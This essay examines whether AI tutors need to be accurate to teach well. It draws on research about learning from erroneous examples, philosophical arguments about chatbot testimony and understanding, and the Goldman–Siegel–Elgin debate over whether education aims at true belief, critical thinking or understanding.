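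It's also unclear why accuracy should make a tutor unpopular. Rowe and Schuwirth point to a hospital prescribing system in which doctors overrode 91% of drug safety alerts. But their lesson is about a system that interrupts people too often, and a tutor can be accurate without doing that. A school choosing between two similarly designed chatbots may not face any trade-off. The argument applies better to a choice between a chatbot and an excellent textbook that few students open, or between using today's chatbot and waiting several years for a better one.

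Errors could drive students away. The notes call the assumption that error rate and usage are independent "almost certainly wrong", and mention research on people who abandon a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake. If that happens with tutors, accuracy increases usage. Students who notice errors may also leave while those who don't notice them, and are harmed most by them, carry on.

A school also can't assume that students will use a chatbot just because it is available. In the large Khanmigo study that Barshay reported, students often didn't want the chatbot's questions. Students who do use a chatbot may be giving up something better, such as an hour of working through problems with a friend.

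The conflict is especially clear in health education, where a degree also certifies that someone is safe to practise. Some of Rowe and Schuwirth's colleagues would rather have graduates who know less, as long as what they know is right. Rowe and Schuwirth reply that disengaged students still make errors, because they fill the gaps with guesswork and things they heard from other students. They would rather see 70% of students engage deeply with a source that is 90% accurate than 30% with a perfect one. Their argument is persuasive for general understanding, but much less so for a drug dose, which a school can teach from a checked source and test directly.

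### Whether checking errors trains judgement

A stronger claim is that errors are useful, not just tolerable. In the early essay, Rowe argues that students who know a chatbot is sometimes wrong will learn to compare sources and doubt confident statements. Rowe also states, again without a reference, that students taught with imperfect AI tutors score better on information literacy than students taught with traditional sources. Rowe and Schuwirth later wrote that errors help only if students have the tools and training to find them.

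Education researchers have for years studied a related method that uses *erroneous examples*, which are worked solutions with at least one wrong step. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* describes a subtraction in which the solver forgot to carry a one. In 52 − 38, for instance, a solver might borrow a ten and subtract 8 from 12 to get 4, but then forget about the borrowed ten and work out 5 − 3 = 2, which gives 24 instead of 14. To find the mistake, a student has to follow the procedure step by step.

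Studying worked examples that contain errors could help students learn, but it could also overload them. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory in which people learn by getting stuck, reflecting and repairing what went wrong. Students can easily accept a correct step without thinking about it, whereas a wrong step makes them work out what the rule is and when it applies. But people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a beginner hunting for an error may have no attention left for learning the method.

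*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Students who studied the erroneous examples learned slightly more on average, by 0.136 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. Erroneous examples worked better when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

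Results in mathematics are less encouraging. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) found in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* that worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations overall. The effect was larger for correct examples alone than for incorrect examples or a mixture. The benefits were smaller when students were prompted to explain the examples. This seems to contradict Alemdag and colleagues, possibly because Barbieri and colleagues included correct examples, which have no error to explain.

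The evidence on mixing correct and erroneous examples is also inconsistent. Wesenberg and colleagues list seven studies that compared a mixture with correct examples alone, and the mixture worked better in six. The advantage was clearest when the researchers told students to compare the two solutions. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit from adding erroneous examples to an online tutor for fractions (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues inferred from records of students' actions that erroneous examples may be more confusing and frustrating than ordinary problems, even when students learn from them (*More confusion and frustration, better learning*, 2019).

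Whether students benefit from wrong examples seems to depend on what they already know. Wesenberg and colleagues describe two studies in which students with little prior knowledge learned more from correct examples alone, while students with more knowledge did better when some or all of the examples were wrong. Another study found that wrong examples helped only the weaker students, but it compared wrong examples with a combination of correct examples and problem-solving, so the results are hard to compare with those of the other two. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* also limits the benefit to subjects with clear rules, such as mathematics and physics, and to learners with suitable knowledge. Students who ask a chatbot to explain something often lack that knowledge.

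An experiment by Wesenberg and colleagues offers a little support for the idea that errors improve judgement. They taught 83 university students a method of mental arithmetic, first showing some a correct example and others an erroneous one. The order made no difference to how much students learned, but those who saw the erroneous example first judged their own performance more accurately.

### What the error needs

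A chatbot's accidental errors lack the deliberate design of erroneous examples made for teaching. According to *Learning from errors?*, an erroneous example contains a common, well-documented misconception, prompts or hints, and the correct solution. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university's summary of a review of 40 studies, advises teachers to ask why a step is wrong and how to fix it, to explain why the error happened, and to avoid overwhelming beginners.

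An error is useful only if someone marks it as an error and explains it. When a chatbot makes a mistake while tutoring, it presents the mistake as correct, and the student has no correct version to compare it with. The mistake may not be one that students commonly make, either. A teacher can turn it into a good lesson by saving the conversation and asking the class to find the faulty step, but by then the chatbot has already misled someone, unless the teacher was the one using it.

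Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, tested the idea with real chatbot errors in an experiment with 220 students on a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six homework assignments ended with a hard problem, chosen because ChatGPT-4o consistently failed to solve it. About half the students solved the problem themselves. The others gave it to ChatGPT and graded the answer, saying whether the algorithm and its proof worked and whether any fault was minor or major. After three assignments the two groups swapped tasks.

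In one problem, students had to design the longest possible fairground ride from spare parts, each of which climbs and drops by a given number of feet. The ride had to start and end on the ground and never go below it. A correct solution first sorts the parts by how low each one dips, then builds a two-dimensional table of the possible combinations. ChatGPT did not sort the parts and often used a table with only one dimension. A student who could explain why that approach fails had understood the main idea of the problem.

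Students got higher homework marks when they evaluated ChatGPT's answers than when they solved problems, although the two tasks had different marking schemes. The advantage didn't carry over to exams. On the midterm, the evaluators averaged 60.7 out of 101 and the solvers 61.8. The groups then swapped tasks, and on the final exam the evaluators averaged 59.1 out of 113 and the solvers 58.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the same group of students was about a point ahead both times.

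The final exam also had a question that used the same idea as one of the homework problems. Students who had evaluated ChatGPT's attempt at that problem averaged 5.4 out of 15, and those who had solved it averaged 5.8, again with no significant difference. The midterm had a similar question, but at least half of each group scored zero on it, so it is of little use for comparing them.

Grading a chatbot's answer did no measurable harm compared with solving a hard problem, so it is a reasonable alternative for teachers whose students can easily get a chatbot to do their homework. But the result doesn't support the stronger claim that checking errors teaches students more. The experiment was also a modest test, because the evaluated problem was worth only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment. And the exams measured knowledge of algorithms, so students might have become better at catching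 a chatbot's mistakes without any effect on their marks.

Dickey and colleagues' students also knew they were supposed to look for faults. They were in their third year and could draw on lectures and classmates. A twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot about fractions isn't in that position and hasn't been told to grade the reply.

Students may learn more from their own mistakes than from anyone else's. Mera and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed the second word of a pair, such as "pond" and "frog", before seeing it. They usually guessed wrong, but later remembered more of the right words from these pairs than from pairs they had simply read. Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, asked undergraduates to write false versions of scientific statements on purpose and then correct them. They became better at applying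 the ideas to a distant subject, for example using what they had learned about vaccines to answer questions about forest management. This method helped them more than spotting and correcting other students' errors.

If Wong is right, checking a chatbot's mistakes is a weaker exercise than making and correcting your own. But the basic finding that deliberate mistakes improve memory is in doubt. Mera and colleagues tried to reproduce it twice, once in a laboratory and once online, and found no significant benefit over copying out the correct statement. They didn't repeat Wong's comparison with other people's errors, so that result rests on a single experiment with 40 students.

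Even if checking errors trains judgement, schools don't need an inaccurate tutor to provide the practice. A teacher can ask an accurate chatbot to write a solution with a particular mistake, check the result, and tell the class that one step is wrong. This lets the teacher choose how hard the mistake is to find and which misconception it illustrates. As chatbots improve, this method also becomes more practical than relying on accidental errors, which become rarer and are likely to be harder for students to spot.

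## The case that even a faultless chatbot may not teach

Some philosophers and educators doubt that removing every error from a chatbot would make it a good teacher. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding* (2025), the philosopher Federica Malfatti imagines a future version called ChatGPT 95, whose developers have given it only the best available information. When it has no answer, it says so and points the user to a better source. Malfatti has no doubt that people could gain knowledge from ChatGPT 95, but asks whether they would also gain *understanding*, a grasp of how the facts of a subject are connected.

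Some philosophers think that understanding why something happens is just knowing the correct explanation. By that standard, ChatGPT 95 would produce understanding, since it could supply correct explanations. Malfatti assumes instead that understanding also depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together. For example, a student may have memorised that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons and still believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. Another true statement may not help that student unless somebody notices that the two beliefs conflict.

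### What Malfatti expects of a teacher

Teachers notice such clashes by working out how the world looks to the student, an ability that Malfatti calls epistemic empathy. In Malfatti's example, a student on a school trip to Lake Constance in mid-November sees a flock of flamingos and suggests that they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher realises that the student thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos. The teacher replies that there is no zoo nearby and that climate change has probably driven the birds there. The teacher adds that it is warm enough for everyone to wear shirts, and mentions the green parrots they saw in the school courtyard the week before. The student already knew about the parrots, the warm weather and climate change, but had not connected them with the flamingos.

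Malfatti also wants teachers to care about students' understanding, sometimes against the students' own wishes. A student who only wants to win trivia nights may be happy to memorise isolated facts, and a caring teacher would try to change that. A caring teacher may also leave a falsehood uncorrected. If a five-year-old thinks the force of gravity makes a ball fall, Malfatti would not replace this with a more accurate explanation about the curvature of spacetime, because the child could not use it.

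But teachers do not have to believe what they teach. Malfatti discusses Stella, an imaginary creationist who teaches evolution well because she thinks teachers have a duty to follow the scientific evidence. Her students learn about evolution even though she does not believe in it.

Malfatti then tried a few messages on ChatGPT 4.0. One mentioned wild flamingos at Lake Constance and added "Weird, right?" ChatGPT suggested that the birds had strayed during migration, escaped from captivity or been released on purpose. It impressed Malfatti by offering explanations without being directly asked, and by offering several instead of one. When Malfatti claimed that the Earth is flat, ChatGPT described the scientific consensus and encouraged a critical look at the evidence. When Malfatti asked for help persuading sceptical friends, it listed arguments that flat-Earthers use but warned that science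 does not support them.

Malfatti concludes that ChatGPT sometimes behaves exactly as an empathetic and caring teacher would. It adapts its answers to types of people, such as four-year-olds, and Malfatti expects that a version with enough information about each user could adapt to individuals. But ChatGPT only predicts text, so Malfatti thinks it can never care *about* a student, even if it takes good care of the student's learning.

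ChatGPT's flamingo reply is less impressive than that of Malfatti's imaginary teacher. The teacher ruled out the zoo and connected the birds to things the student had seen, while ChatGPT included the zoo in its list and made no such connections, though it had no information about the person asking. Malfatti also judged the replies without testing whether anyone understood more after reading them.

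It is not clear why the missing motive should matter to a student. Malfatti argues that people who care behave well more consistently. A teacher who only obeyed orders might teach that the Earth is flat if the head teacher demanded it. That is a good reason to prefer a caring teacher to an indifferent one, but it concerns reliability, and ChatGPT 95 is reliable by definition. If ChatGPT 95 also responded to each student's confusion as well as the flamingo teacher did, Malfatti's argument would give little reason to expect its students to understand less.

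Malfatti ends with a different worry, that schools may change to suit chatbots. Engineers automated dishwashing by building a closed box in which washing dishes is a simple mechanical job, rather than a robot that stands at the sink. Malfatti suspects that education could change in a similar way if schools came to value separate pieces of information, which chatbots supply easily.

### Whether true statements can be bullshit

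Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argue in *Bullshit universities* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) against replacing teachers with AI, however accurate it becomes. They think universities have already started moving in that direction, with larger classes, multiple-choice tests and essays that students piece together from sources.

Sparrow and Flenady start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, but bullshitters only want to affect their audience, and can do so with true statements. Sparrow and Flenady think that chatbots produce bullshit because machines care about nothing, including truth. They add that a language model learns from what people have written and how people respond to its answers, and can rarely check either against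 the world. In *Cut the bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025), they also reject the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a chatbot is normally trying to describe the world and sometimes fails.

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, disagrees. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he argues that a chatbot lacks the ulterior motive that Frankfurt's bullshitter has. Someone rehearsing a play is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting. A passage from Frankfurt quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* supports this reading, because it describes bullshitters as necessarily trying to deceive people about what they are up to.

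*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the objection by defining bullshit as a way of producing text. A process that rewards statements for sounding convincing, whether or not they are accurate, produces bullshit even though there is no bullshitter. By this definition, whether a model produces bullshit depends on how developers train it, and they do train models to give fewer false answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of how indifferent a model is to truth, which would be pointless if every model were completely indifferent.

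Routledge compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. If ChatGPT 95's answers followed the best evidence as closely as Malfatti imagines, calling them bullshit would reveal little about what a student could learn from them. Routledge also argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the label undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI does in education.

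### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Sparrow and Flenady also make an argument that doesn't rely on the word "bullshit". Most of what people know comes from *testimony*, or being told something by someone else. Telling is an act, and people deserve blame if they do it dishonestly or carelessly. In *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), they argue that nobody can sensibly blame a machine, because nobody could tell whether it felt remorse or suffered when punished. They conclude that machines can't give testimony because they can't answer for what they say.

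Sparrow and Flenady go further and call a chatbot's sentences meaningless. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but does not move to leave. The child does not understand the words, because anyone who did would run. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT can say that a red thing is not green but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, though, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that machines cannot be responsible. The argument also makes little practical difference to students, who understand the sentences in the ordinary way.

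Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can learn from a machine with a good record. They compare a chatbot to a parrot, also from Brandom, that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot is not telling anyone anything, but its squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby, just as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. An accurate chatbot's answers can be evidence too. But a person has to vouch for the machine, and that person remains responsible if it is wrong.

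According to the thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, some philosophers would rather change the concept of testimony to fit AI. A chatbot's answers could then be called testimony, but a student would still need a reason to trust them.

### Whether a good record is enough

Students also learn from textbooks without meeting the authors, and many could not name them. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* (Plate and Hutson, 2025), a rebuttal of Flenady and Sparrow, points out that people have for centuries learned from tools that are not agents. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a textbook has an author who chose the words and whom readers can blame for mistakes. A chatbot's designers may never see the sentences it produces. Plato had a similar worry about writing, because an absent author cannot defend the words. Universities deal with this problem by naming authors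 and training students to assess what they read.

For simple facts, a record of correct answers seems to be enough to justify trust. A student can trust a calculator that gives 391 for 17 × 23, even though nobody has vouched for that particular answer, because calculators are reliable at multiplication. A student could trust a chatbot about the boiling point of ethanol for the same reason, if someone had checked its answers to many similar questions and found them correct.

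A chatbot whose final answers are usually correct may still explain them badly, and a good record in algebra is little help in judging its answers about history. A student who doubts an explanation can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but someone would need to check those too. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that language models will preserve the general patterns of human testimony better than details such as who made a claim and what counts against it. Students need such details when experts disagree.

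A school could take on some of the responsibility that a chatbot lacks. Sparrow and Flenady accept that it may be enough if someone with a record of sound judgement has observed a machine's reliability over time. A maths department could test a chatbot on its own syllabus, recommend it for the topics where it did well, and investigate any mistakes that students reported. Students would then rely on the department's judgement, as they do when it chooses a textbook. However, the department can only check a sample of the chatbot's answers, whereas it can read the whole textbook.

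Flenady and Sparrow object most strongly to making students responsible instead. Universities that tell students to check everything a chatbot produces ask them to vouch for its answers in a subject they have not yet learned. Plate and Hutson think calling this "perverse" undermines students' agency and critical thinking. But if beginners have trouble recognising a chatbot's errors, as Wineburg and Ziv argue, telling them they are responsible will not make those errors easier to spot. The testimony argument is therefore a good reason for schools to name somebody responsible for a chatbot, but it does not show that students could not learn from a faultless one.

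### Trusting a tool that is usually right

People who use a reliable computer system tend to trust it too much, a problem known as *automation bias*. Sparrow and Flenady think this is particularly a problem with systems that are generally reliable but still make mistakes. Watching for rare errors is often more demanding than doing the work oneself, and people underestimate the risk of failures they seldom see. Sparrow and Flenady expect teachers to stop reading essays if an AI system usually grades them accurately, even though the university will still hold the teachers responsible for mistakes. A student has even less reason to keep checking a tutor that is nearly always right.

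Even so, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily leave students with more false beliefs. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in a hundred answers and students catch half of them, so five get through. An improved version makes two errors, but students trust it so much that they catch neither, so two get through. The improved version would let more errors through only if students had been catching more than 80% of the old version's errors, which is unlikely for beginners.

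This calculation leaves out AI's effect on students' ability to check its answers. Sparrow and Flenady argue that the more students use AI in their studies, the less likely they are to develop the knowledge they need to judge what it tells them. Flenady and Sparrow also predict a vicious circle, in which students who deal mainly with machines become less engaged and therefore less critical of what the machines produce. These effects would do less damage with ChatGPT 95, whose answers would seldom need correcting, but its users would still be poorly prepared to judge a newspaper article or a politician's speech.

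### The effort that produces learning

Benjamin Riley complained in 2024 that nobody knew how often chatbots made mistakes, but his biggest concern would apply even to a chatbot that made none. He told Langreo (2024), in *Don't Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns*, that he worried most about using AI to tutor children, because the tool will "automate cognition for you". Students who rely on it to do their work put less effort into thinking and so learn less. In *AI in the Classroom Is Often Harmful* (2025), the education writer Alfie Kohn repeats a novelist's comparison with taking a forklift to the gym, where it may lift the weights perfectly without making its owner any fitter.

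AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn?* (2025), by a cognitive psychologist, explains why effort matters. Experienced cyclists ride almost automatically, but only because they spent many hours practising slowly and deliberately. Academic skills develop in a similar way. A student who copies a chatbot's solution misses this practice, and if the solution is correct, the problem may go unnoticed until a test.

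Sparrow and Flenady apply this to writing. People often discover what they think by searching for the right words, so a student who has a chatbot write an essay may never work out the ideas the essay was supposed to develop. Many people who recommend AI as a writing aid learned to write without it, so they can tell when its text misrepresents their thoughts, but a student who has only learned to write prompts may not be able to.

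But effort is useful only when it goes into what the lesson is meant to teach. A student who spends half an hour deciphering a badly printed worksheet has worked hard without learning any algebra. Riley's exceptions fit this rule, since he accepts that AI can draft lesson plans for teachers and help create materials for students who are learning English. Translating a science worksheet removes an obstacle to learning science, but a student who has a French exercise translated misses the practice it was meant to provide.

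### Chatbots that withhold answers

Riley's objection applies when students lean on a chatbot to do their work. Developers can make this harder by adding *guardrails*, which are instructions or design limits that make the chatbot give hints and questions instead of answers. In *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (2026), John Bailey recognises the danger of giving students answers too early but thinks AI can help if it makes them work harder. If Bailey is right, the effort-first objection applies to a common way of designing and using chatbots, and a better design could answer it.

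A hint can also give away too much. Suppose a student has to solve 3(*x* − 2) = 12. If the chatbot asks what happens when both sides are divided by 3, the student can work out that *x* − 2 = 4, so *x* = 6. But the chatbot has chosen the method, which may be what the exercise was meant to teach. Asking "What could you do first?" would leave that choice to the student, but might be useless to someone who has no idea where to begin. A good chatbot has to judge which question each student needs, and this takes something like Malfatti's epistemic empathy.

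A chatbot with guardrails, which asks questions instead of writing out solutions, also needs to be accurate. It may state fewer facts, but it constantly has to decide whether the student's last step was right. When Khanmigo rejected correct algebra from Barshay and Riley, it made them work harder for no benefit. Guardrails therefore make errors in judging students' work more important, so critics who care most about student effort but accept a chatbot with guardrails have to care about its accuracy too.

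Guardrails also don't stop students from pasting the problem into another chatbot that will solve it. *Why the User-Friendliness of AI Undermines Education* (2026), a philosophical commentary, concludes that chatbots that restore useful difficulty may have a place in education, but that current evidence does not justify using them.

Better questions would not satisfy Sparrow and Flenady, who think that good teachers show students why someone would care about a subject and what honesty and commitment to it look like in practice. A chatbot can't set this example even if its content is perfect, because it never has to overcome the difficulties that students face. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* likewise argues that AI tutors would change the human relationship that learning depends on, even if developers solved the tutors' technical problems. But it accepts that a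 student with a taboo or controversial idea may be better off discussing it with an AI tutor than on an online forum.

This is a strong argument for keeping teachers but a weaker one for excluding chatbots. Sparrow and Flenady admit that much existing education falls short of the standard they set for AI, and Flenady and Sparrow do not want a total ban. An hour of algebra practice with a chatbot at home takes nothing away from a student who still has an inspiring teacher at school. Sparrow and Flenady answer that the teacher may not be there for long, because institutions replace people with machines as soon as machines are cheaper. They call AI "helpers" a Trojan horse for fully automated education. If they are right about the economics, more accurate chatbots would increase the danger, because schools could more easily justify employing fewer teachers.

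## Whether education aims at true belief, understanding or critical thinking

What a chatbot has to do well depends on what teaching is for, and philosophers disagree about that. Alvin Goldman argued that education aims above all at true belief. Harvey Siegel replied that critical thinking is just as basic an aim, while Catherine Elgin puts understanding first.

### Goldman's case for true belief

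Goldman's book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) judges social practices, including news reporting, law courts and schools, by whether they give people true beliefs and protect them from false ones. Philosophers call this approach *veritism*. Goldman uses "knowledge" in a weak sense, to mean only true belief. In passages quoted in *Truth, Thinking, Testimony and Trust* (Siegel, 2003), Goldman writes that science seeks knowledge new to humankind and education seeks knowledge new to the learner.

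Veritism doesn't require rote learning. Goldman thinks schools can also produce true beliefs by motivating students and teaching them how to find things out. He accepts that classes in studio art or musical performance mainly have other aims. Marabini and Moretti explain in *Goldman and Siegel on the epistemic aims of education* that he also thinks the value of a true belief depends on people's interest in the question, so there may be no value in knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach.

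Veritism is the most natural philosophical basis for the accuracy-first view, but the two differ because veritism is about what students end up believing, not what the chatbot tells them. By Goldman's standard, a chatbot has achieved nothing if nobody remembers its accurate explanations.

Veritists also count ignorance as a failure, so Wineburg and Ziv's argument for a chatbot that admits ignorance may not persuade them. In the earlier example, tool A gave 95 right answers and five wrong ones, while tool B gave 78 right and two wrong. If students believe everything they are told, and a false belief does *w* times as much harm as a true belief does good, A scores 95 − 5*w* and B scores 78 − 2*w*. A scores higher unless *w* is above about 5.7, so someone who cares only about truth could choose the tool that makes more errors.

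### Siegel's case for critical thinking

Siegel defines critical thinking as the ability to assess reasons well and the disposition to believe and act on the results. He originally considered it the ultimate aim of education, and in the 2003 paper he still ranked rational belief above true belief. In the 2005 version, he accepted true belief as a basic aim but argued that critical thinking is equally basic.

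Siegel's best-known example involves two students, Maria and Mario, who give the same correct answer in an exam. Maria reasoned her way to it, while Mario was lucky. Teachers think more highly of Maria's belief, and they would still do so if the answer were false. Siegel concludes that good reasoning has a value of its own.

The student who crossed out the sixes in 16/64 is in much the same position as Mario. Goldman can easily explain why a teacher should object to this trick, since it also turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the right answer is 13/32. He calls critical thinking "a useful means" to true belief, and by that standard Maria's method is better because it will produce more right answers.

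Siegel replies that this can't explain why Maria's *present* belief is better. Her belief is already true, so having reached it by a method that usually leads to truth adds nothing, just as a reliable recipe doesn't improve a cake that has already turned out well. But in a note to the 2003 paper, Siegel concedes that his examples may be convincing because of the general connection between good reasoning and truth.

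Siegel also values critical thinking for reasons that have little to do with truth, because it frees students to make up their own minds and involves taking other people's views seriously. Marabini and Moretti agree that such moral and practical reasons exist. A school can therefore make critical thinking a priority even if Goldman is right about the value of reasoning as a route to truth.

### Marabini and Moretti's criticisms

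Marabini and Moretti find Siegel's position more plausible than Goldman's, but think none of Siegel's arguments establishes it. They object to the Maria and Mario example because something can be good as a sign of something else that is good. A doctor who says "that's good" about an X-ray means that it is a sign of health. Maria's belief is similarly a sign that she can reason, and Goldman can value that ability because it leads to truth.

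Siegel also argues that if true belief were the only aim, teachers could brainwash students into it. Marabini and Moretti answer that teachers could still reject brainwashing as unethical, and that deceiving students with fabricated evidence would give them false beliefs. Siegel points out that good teachers give reasons for what they teach. Goldman could reply that giving reasons is an effective way to teach truths, partly because, as Plato noticed, people are more likely to keep a belief when they know why it is true.

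Siegel's remaining argument is that people can't simply see which beliefs are true but have to assess the evidence, so education must aim at good assessment. Marabini and Moretti compare this to a fire brigade, which can put out a fire only by removing its oxygen, fuel or heat. That doesn't make removing oxygen one of the brigade's ultimate aims.

They offer two arguments of their own. One is that treating critical thinking as a basic aim explains both why teachers mustn't brainwash students and why they give reasons, whereas Goldman needs a separate explanation for each. This is a small advantage, because most people already believe the separate explanations, such as that brainwashing is wrong.

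In the other argument, Maria and Mario live in a computer simulation, like the one in the film *The Matrix*. Almost everything they believe about the world is false, however well they reason. Maria reasons carefully to a false answer, and Mario guesses the same one. If Maria's belief is still better than Mario's, this can't be because her reasoning leads to truths about the world, since in the simulation it doesn't.

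Marabini and Moretti quote Buckland's objection, in *Social epistemology and the aim(s) of education* (2016), that an endless series of well-justified false beliefs would not be an educational success. They reply that Maria has still achieved something that Mario hasn't. But doing better than someone who guesses is a low standard for success. Maria could also use her reasoning to prove mathematical theorems, so it would lead her to some truths even in the simulation. The example makes Siegel's view more attractive but doesn't refute Goldman's.

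### Believing what a teacher says

The disagreement also affects how much students should take on trust. Goldman points out that teachers can't give reasons for everything, because each reason would need another. Students must therefore accept some statements without support. Siegel agrees about very young children, but thinks older students usually have grounds for trusting a teacher. His daughter's first-grade teacher taught her a trick for adding nines, and she could see that it gave the right answers. An algebra student gets such grounds by watching the teacher explain new material, answer unexpected questions and talk off the cuff about side issues.

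Marabini and Moretti doubt that such grounds are ever completely independent of what other people say. A child learns what a qualification is, or what makes someone an expert, partly by being told. They suggest that Siegel needs only the weaker requirement that the grounds don't depend on the word of the teacher being trusted. A student could then trust a history teacher on another teacher's recommendation.

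Some of these grounds also apply to chatbots. A student can check a chatbot's number trick, and a teacher can recommend a chatbot for a particular topic. But Siegel's algebra student partly relies on the teacher's fluency. A person who can answer unexpected questions at length usually knows the subject, but a chatbot can do this even when its answers are wrong.

Goldman and Siegel would also judge trust in an accurate chatbot differently. For Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces more truths than falsehoods. A student who always believes a highly accurate chatbot could meet that standard without knowing how accurate it has been. Siegel thinks a belief is justified only if it fits the person's evidence, so the same student would also need some reason to think the chatbot reliable. A school that accepts Siegel's view has to teach students when to trust a chatbot,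 even one that is almost never wrong.

### Understanding and useful falsehoods

A student can have true beliefs and good reasons for them without seeing how they fit together. Malfatti worried that a faultless chatbot might leave students in this position. In *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, Elgin (1999) describes understanding as a matter of how a person's commitments support one another. On this view, understanding includes methods, standards and an awareness of unsolved problems as well as facts. Elgin calls E. D. Hirsch's list of facts that every fourth grader should know "slightly silly", because a good education depends on what children can do with the facts. Beale (2019) notes in *Can you teach what you don’t know?* that Elgin accepts that education also aims to increase knowledge, but gives understanding priority.

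The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) explains how a student can achieve one of these aims without another. Knowledge may be necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Some philosophers think students can understand a subject years before they can follow the evidence well enough to count as knowing it. For example, a ten-year-old can grasp how natural selection would change the colour of a population of moths without being able to assess the genetic evidence for it.

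False statements can help people understand. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they work because they share features with the facts and make those features easier to see. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points with mass but no size. A planet's size makes very little difference to its path around the sun, and leaving it out makes the effects of mass and distance easier to see.

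Teachers often use such falsehoods. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Why is empirical adequacy important in science education?* repeats a description of chemistry teaching as "telling a series of lies of increasing complexity". Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, say that philosophy teachers also have to distort some things, for example by dividing early modern philosophers neatly into rationalists and empiricists. They still want a "tempered respect" for the historical facts.

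A teaching simplification differs from a chatbot's hallucination because students can draw correct conclusions from it. School chemistry often shows electrons circling the nucleus in shells, like planets. Electrons don't follow such paths, but the picture correctly shows that sodium has one electron in its outer shell and that chlorine is one short of a full shell. A student can work out from this that the two combine one to one, as they do in table salt. If a chatbot says that sodium has two outer electrons, the same reasoning leads the student to conclude wrongly that each sodium atom combines with two chlorine atoms.

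The shell picture is partly false, but it is right about what matters for the problem. Chemists also know where it fails, so a teacher can replace it when students reach topics that need a better model. Nobody has chosen a chatbot's hallucination for what it leaves out or worked out where it can safely be used, so it may be wrong about exactly the feature the student needs. It could happen to be a helpful simplification, but the student would have no way to tell.

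Useful falsehoods are a less serious problem for Goldman than they appear. Nawar (2021) divides the truth-centred view that Elgin attacks into two claims: that something like true belief or knowledge is the fundamental value, and that people should aim to believe only truths. A student can use the shell picture without believing that electrons move like planets, and still come to the true belief that sodium and chlorine combine one to one. Goldman can therefore treat the picture as a means to true beliefs, provided students learn that it is only a picture.

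Teachers don't always make clear that the shell picture of the atom is a model. *How to Justify Teaching False Science* argues that knowingly teaching false science conflicts with the value of teaching only what is true, and that this conflict can be only partly resolved. It proposes that science lessons aim at an understanding of how science works, with more history and philosophy. A chatbot used in such lessons should be able to say that the shell picture is a model and explain what it is good for. Someone checking the chatbot's answers also shouldn't count every simplification as a mistake, since a chatbot that never simplified could look more accurate but be harder to learn from.

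### Whether thinking can be taught without facts

People who put thinking first sometimes argue that children need skills but not much stored knowledge, because they can always look things up (Willingham and Hirsch, 2026). Chatbots make looking things up even easier. Willingham and Hirsch report that this argument has since gone out of fashion in education, and that all of today's best-selling reading programmes in the US advertise how much knowledge they teach.

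In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argues against teaching thinking separately. He accepts that students can learn particular ways of thinking. In one experiment, college students who had practised evaluating evidence in a psychology class later evaluated psychological evidence better than students who had studied principles of memory instead. The difficulty is getting students to apply these ways of thinking elsewhere. Educators once hoped that Latin would make students more logical, but students who took it did not improve more on standardised tests than those who took other subjects.

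Critical thinking depends on knowledge partly because good thinking differs between subjects. A literary critic and a mathematician accept different things as evidence. Even applying a general rule may require specialised knowledge. An experimenter should make the treatment and comparison groups alike in every relevant way, but somebody testing a teaching method needs to know what affects learning to decide which differences are relevant. Knowledge also frees attention for thinking. A chess expert who sees a king, a castle and three pawns as one defensive position has more attention left for the next move.

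If Willingham is right, a chatbot's factual errors matter even to someone who cares only about critical thinking. The argument that a student who can test claims can later replace a wrong fact holds only if the student has enough correct knowledge to test that fact. A student whose chemistry is full of errors has little to compare a new claim against, however willing they are to question it.

The best reply begins by distinguishing the requirements of critical thinking from the aim of education. Marabini and Moretti's fire brigade example is useful here too. If students need knowledge to think well, knowledge may be a means to good thinking rather than education's ultimate aim.

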